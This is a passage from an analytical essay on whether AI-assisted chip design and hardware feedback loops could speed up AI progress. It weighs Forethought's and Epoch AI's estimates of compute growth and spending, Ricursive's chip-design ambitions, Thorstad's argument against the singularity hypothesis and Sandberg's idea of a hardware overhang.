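The gains here are measured in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware. In the gradual scenario, progress accelerates only because of the hardware loops. In the rapid scenario, AI far surpasses human ability before the hardware loops contribute much, and the loops then mainly determine how much further AI improves.

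Forethought also estimates how far each loop could go before it approaches physical limits. Software could become about 10^12 times as efficient, chip technology could improve about 10^6-fold, and chip production could grow about 10^5-fold using energy available on Earth. At recent rates (3-fold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for chips), software would take about 25 years to improve that much and chip technology about 46. The software figure is especially uncertain because it combines an assumption that the first AI to match top human experts will need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does with a guess that methods ten million times as efficient as the brain's are possible.

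Which loop drives progress would also affect who controls it. Forethought expects a software explosion to favour whoever already owns the most AI chips, probably in the United States. An explosion that needed new chip technology would give influence to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. One that needed many new factories could favour countries that build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

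Guesses about how much automation would help at first give some support to the software-first position. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) cites estimates that automating software research would make software progress 2 to 20 times as fast. For hardware, it relies on interviews from a report on chip design. The interviewees thought an AI chip designer working 100 times as fast as people might raise performance per dollar by a factor of 1.5 to 4 in the next year. Forethought takes this to mean that hardware progress would be 2 to 4 times as fast.

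More recent data show price-performance growing 1.49-fold a year, so the low end of that range would be no speed-up, and the high end would be about 3.5 times the current rate. In the first row of the spending table, chips that improved four times as fast would make training compute grow 56% faster, a large change but well below the upper estimates for software.

All of this assumes that software research can speed up without a matching increase in compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily researchers can replace compute in two ways and got opposite answers, so Forethought could be right about the order of events and the software loop could still stall early for lack of chips.

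### Compute as the pace-setter

Other forecasters expect physical production to determine the pace of AI progress. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI calls compute growth "the key physical trend driving frontier AI progress". It argues that this growth can't continue at its present rate for long unless AI transforms the economy.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Their compute can therefore grow faster than the world's total for a while, as they take a larger share of the chip industry's output. If they quadruple their compute each year while the total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total.

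To keep quadrupling even then, the industry would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Three doublings would bring annual spending to $8 trillion, or around 7% of what the world now produces in a year. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Some of the slowdown has already happened. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI says growth may have slowed further, although the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

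Money is a less certain limit. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that third-quarter capital spending by five of the largest cloud and data-centre companies would exceed the cash from their operations (*AI data centers*). But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic closely and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

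If Epoch AI is right about the limits, developers will move down the rows of the spending table, and better chips will become more valuable just as money and factories become scarcer. But improvements from new chips will still arrive slowly, so on this view, AI would help with chip design for a long time without accelerating overall progress.

The argument's weak point is the step from slower compute growth to slower AI progress. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop when the labs run out of room to expand, since chips will still improve and companies can keep doing research with the compute they have. Researchers would also have more reason to look for methods that work well without more compute, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest.

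### Chips designed in weeks

Ricursive's founders expect better chips to make a difference much sooner. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, they think chip design has become the critical bottleneck for AI, because a new chip typically takes years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Radical Ventures, an investor in the company, writes in *Ricursive Intelligence* that the company aims to cut that time from years to weeks.

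Faster chip design would help even if AI designed chips no better than people do. If designing a chip took weeks, engineers could design it for an existing model instead of guessing what future models will need. Researchers could then adapt the next model to the chip. Goldie and Mirhoseini call this "co-design and co-evolution of workloads, applications and chips".

Cheaper design would also make it worthwhile to produce specialized chips in small numbers. A $300 million design adds $3,000 to the cost of each chip if a company makes 100,000 of them, but $30,000 if it makes 10,000. If AI cut the design cost to $10 million, design would add only $1,000 per chip in a batch of 10,000. Many companies that now buy general-purpose chips could then afford to design their own.

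Epoch AI's price data suggest that Google's custom TPU v6e chip provided about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 at the end of 2025. The data use what Google paid to have its chips made, while the Nvidia price includes a large profit margin, so some of the gap, perhaps most of it, comes from avoiding that margin rather than from better engineering.

An advantage of 2.5 times could still speed up progress. If all buyers gained it over three years, it would add a factor of about 1.36 a year, enough to double the rate of improvement in the spending example during that time. The rate would then return to normal unless AI kept finding gains that large. A shortage of manufacturing capacity would also limit the benefit.

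A system that only designs chips could still speed up the hardware loop, so the criticism Peddie reports in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*, that self-improving AI works only for narrow tasks, isn't decisive. The time needed for manufacturing and testing is a more serious problem for the founders' forecast. On Jalapeño's schedule, even a one-month design would only about halve the whole cycle, and Ricursive has not yet published an example of a manufactured chip that shows such a saving.

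### Exponential hardware, linear gains

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that better hardware would produce rapidly growing intelligence. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* cites a 2022 study by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential improvements in hardware had brought only linear gains in performance. Thorstad uses this finding to argue against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that the intelligence of AI systems might double every 18 months, much like the power of their chips. If each equal step in performance needs several times as much computing as the last, that growing requirement could cancel out the extra help from AI.

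Recent data fit the linear pattern. Since September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen roughly linearly, by about 14 points a year, even though training compute grows exponentially. In Ho and colleagues' formula, capability also rises linearly when compute grows exponentially.

But AI's usefulness can grow exponentially even when its test scores rise in a straight line. If each ECI point makes research labour 3% more productive, a year's gain of 14 points would make it 1.5 times as productive. If each point adds 9%, the yearly factor is 3.3. Thorstad's evidence counts against the assumption that intelligence doubles whenever chips do. It doesn't settle whether AI's contribution to research grows fast enough to overcome the rising difficulty, because that depends on how much each point raises research productivity.

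### When hardware waits for software

Cheap hardware could also make the arrival of human-level AI more sudden. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) started from several AI researchers' argument that processors more powerful than the brain would become cheap within a few decades and that programmers would then produce human-level AI within about twenty years, so it should arrive before 2060. Critics usually object that having powerful computers doesn't mean knowing how to write the software. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right.

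Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) argues that the pace would depend on whether hardware or software is the main obstacle to human-level AI. If hardware is the main obstacle, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as a leading project can afford the computers. There will be little spare computing power for additional copies, so the AI workforce can at first grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. If software is the main obstacle, hardware will keep improving while researchers search for the missing ideas. When they find them, the computers will be far more powerful than one human-level AI needs. This surplus, called a hardware overhang, would let the project run many copies, or much faster ones, almost at once.

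For example, suppose a project could afford the hardware for one human-level AI in 2030, but nobody found the right methods until 2045. If price-performance improved 1.35-fold a year in the meantime, the same budget would pay for about 90 copies. Sandberg concluded that an early breakthrough should lead to fairly gradual growth and a late one to a sharp jump. He considered a sharp jump more dangerous because people would have little time to make the AI safe.

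Narrow AI tools such as AlphaChip and ArchAgent can improve chips without bringing researchers any closer to the ideas that AI software still lacks. If those missing ideas are what holds AI back, better chips will hardly change when the breakthrough comes. They will enlarge the hardware overhang, which is the surplus computing power available once the ideas are found.

The main objection to the argument is that developers no longer leave much hardware unused. They build the largest models they can afford, and Sandberg expected no overhang in that case. Epoch AI reports that AI chip rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and it warned in May that a compute shortage was probably near. Sandberg's evidence for a weak link between hardware and AI performance also predates the recent growth in training. He noted that hardware had become a billion times more powerful since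 1970 without an equally radical improvement in AI. Since he wrote, larger training runs have repeatedly produced better systems.

Epoch AI's estimates also imply a rough limit on how much hardware one company could add. OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so taking over every other AI chip in operation would have given it only 7 to 10 times as much compute.

But busy chips can still create an overhang, because their owners can give them new work. OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Suppose, for illustration, that a human-level AI needed ten H100s to run. OpenAI could then have run 170,000 copies by stopping all its other work, which would have meant giving up revenue and experiments. Forethought estimates that the leading laboratories each had only a few hundred people working on software research in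 2025. The size of the jump depends more on how little compute the new AI needs than on whether any chips were idle beforehand.

### Could anyone see the hardware loop in the data?

The steady ECI trend is evidence against a large general acceleration so far. If AI had recently doubled the speed of every kind of progress behind the index, the index's yearly gain should have risen from 14 points towards 28. Instead, the index has risen in a nearly straight line since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability improved by only about 6 points a year.

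The timing suggests that better chips did not start the faster trend. A change in methods came first, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, first appear in Epoch AI's sales data in the last quarter of that year. They may have helped to sustain the trend.

A faster hardware loop would add little to the index's yearly gain. If price-performance improved 1.82-fold a year instead of 1.35-fold, the extra compute would raise that gain from 14 points to about 16, at Cunningham and colleagues' rate of 4.5 points per doubling of compute. Two successive versions of the same company's model can differ by half that much. Raising spending growth from 3.7-fold to 5-fold a year would increase the yearly gain by the same amount as the faster hardware loop.

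Chip lead times are another reason the 2026 scores can't test the hardware loop. If a chip takes 30 months from the start of its design to useful work, the chips entering service in late 2026 were started in early 2024, when AI could do much less of the design. Steady progress today is therefore evidence about the software loop and older tools such as AlphaChip, but almost none about the design agents that appeared in 2026.

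| Measurement | Recent figure | Would it reveal faster chip improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year | Barely, because the effect is small and many other changes look the same |
| Compute used in frontier training | 5× a year | Only after allowing for spending and the length of training runs |
| Computing power of new AI chips | 2.5× a year | Only after allowing for spending |
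| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6× in a year | In part, but better software also raises it |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.49× a year | Yes, if the data cover several generations of chips |

The capacity to run agents is a useful addition because it reflects performance on actual work. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that this capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 could come from faster memory, better connections between chips or more efficient software. Better kernels written by AI would increase the capacity to run agents, but not the chips' total peak speed.

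Performance per dollar is the most direct measure of how better designs make compute cheaper, but it moves in jumps. From 2023 to mid-2024 it grew at 6% a year. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Most of that change came from one new generation, so comparing the two periods would wrongly suggest that chip progress had become about 12 times as fast.

Epoch AI's uncertainty range for growth in price-performance over the full three years is 36–66% a year. If AI doubled the underlying rate, price-performance would grow by about 122% a year, and the change should be detectable with three more years of data. If AI made the underlying rate only 20% faster, growth would be about 61% a year, which is still inside the current range.

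Even a clear increase might not come from the hardware loop. Nvidia could raise the figure by cutting its profit margin, and Google could raise the average by selling more TPUs. But a chip that does twice as many calculations at half the precision wouldn't count as better, because Epoch AI's measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. The series currently ends in the last quarter of 2025, before Jalapeño or any other chip designed with the newest agents went on sale or into service.
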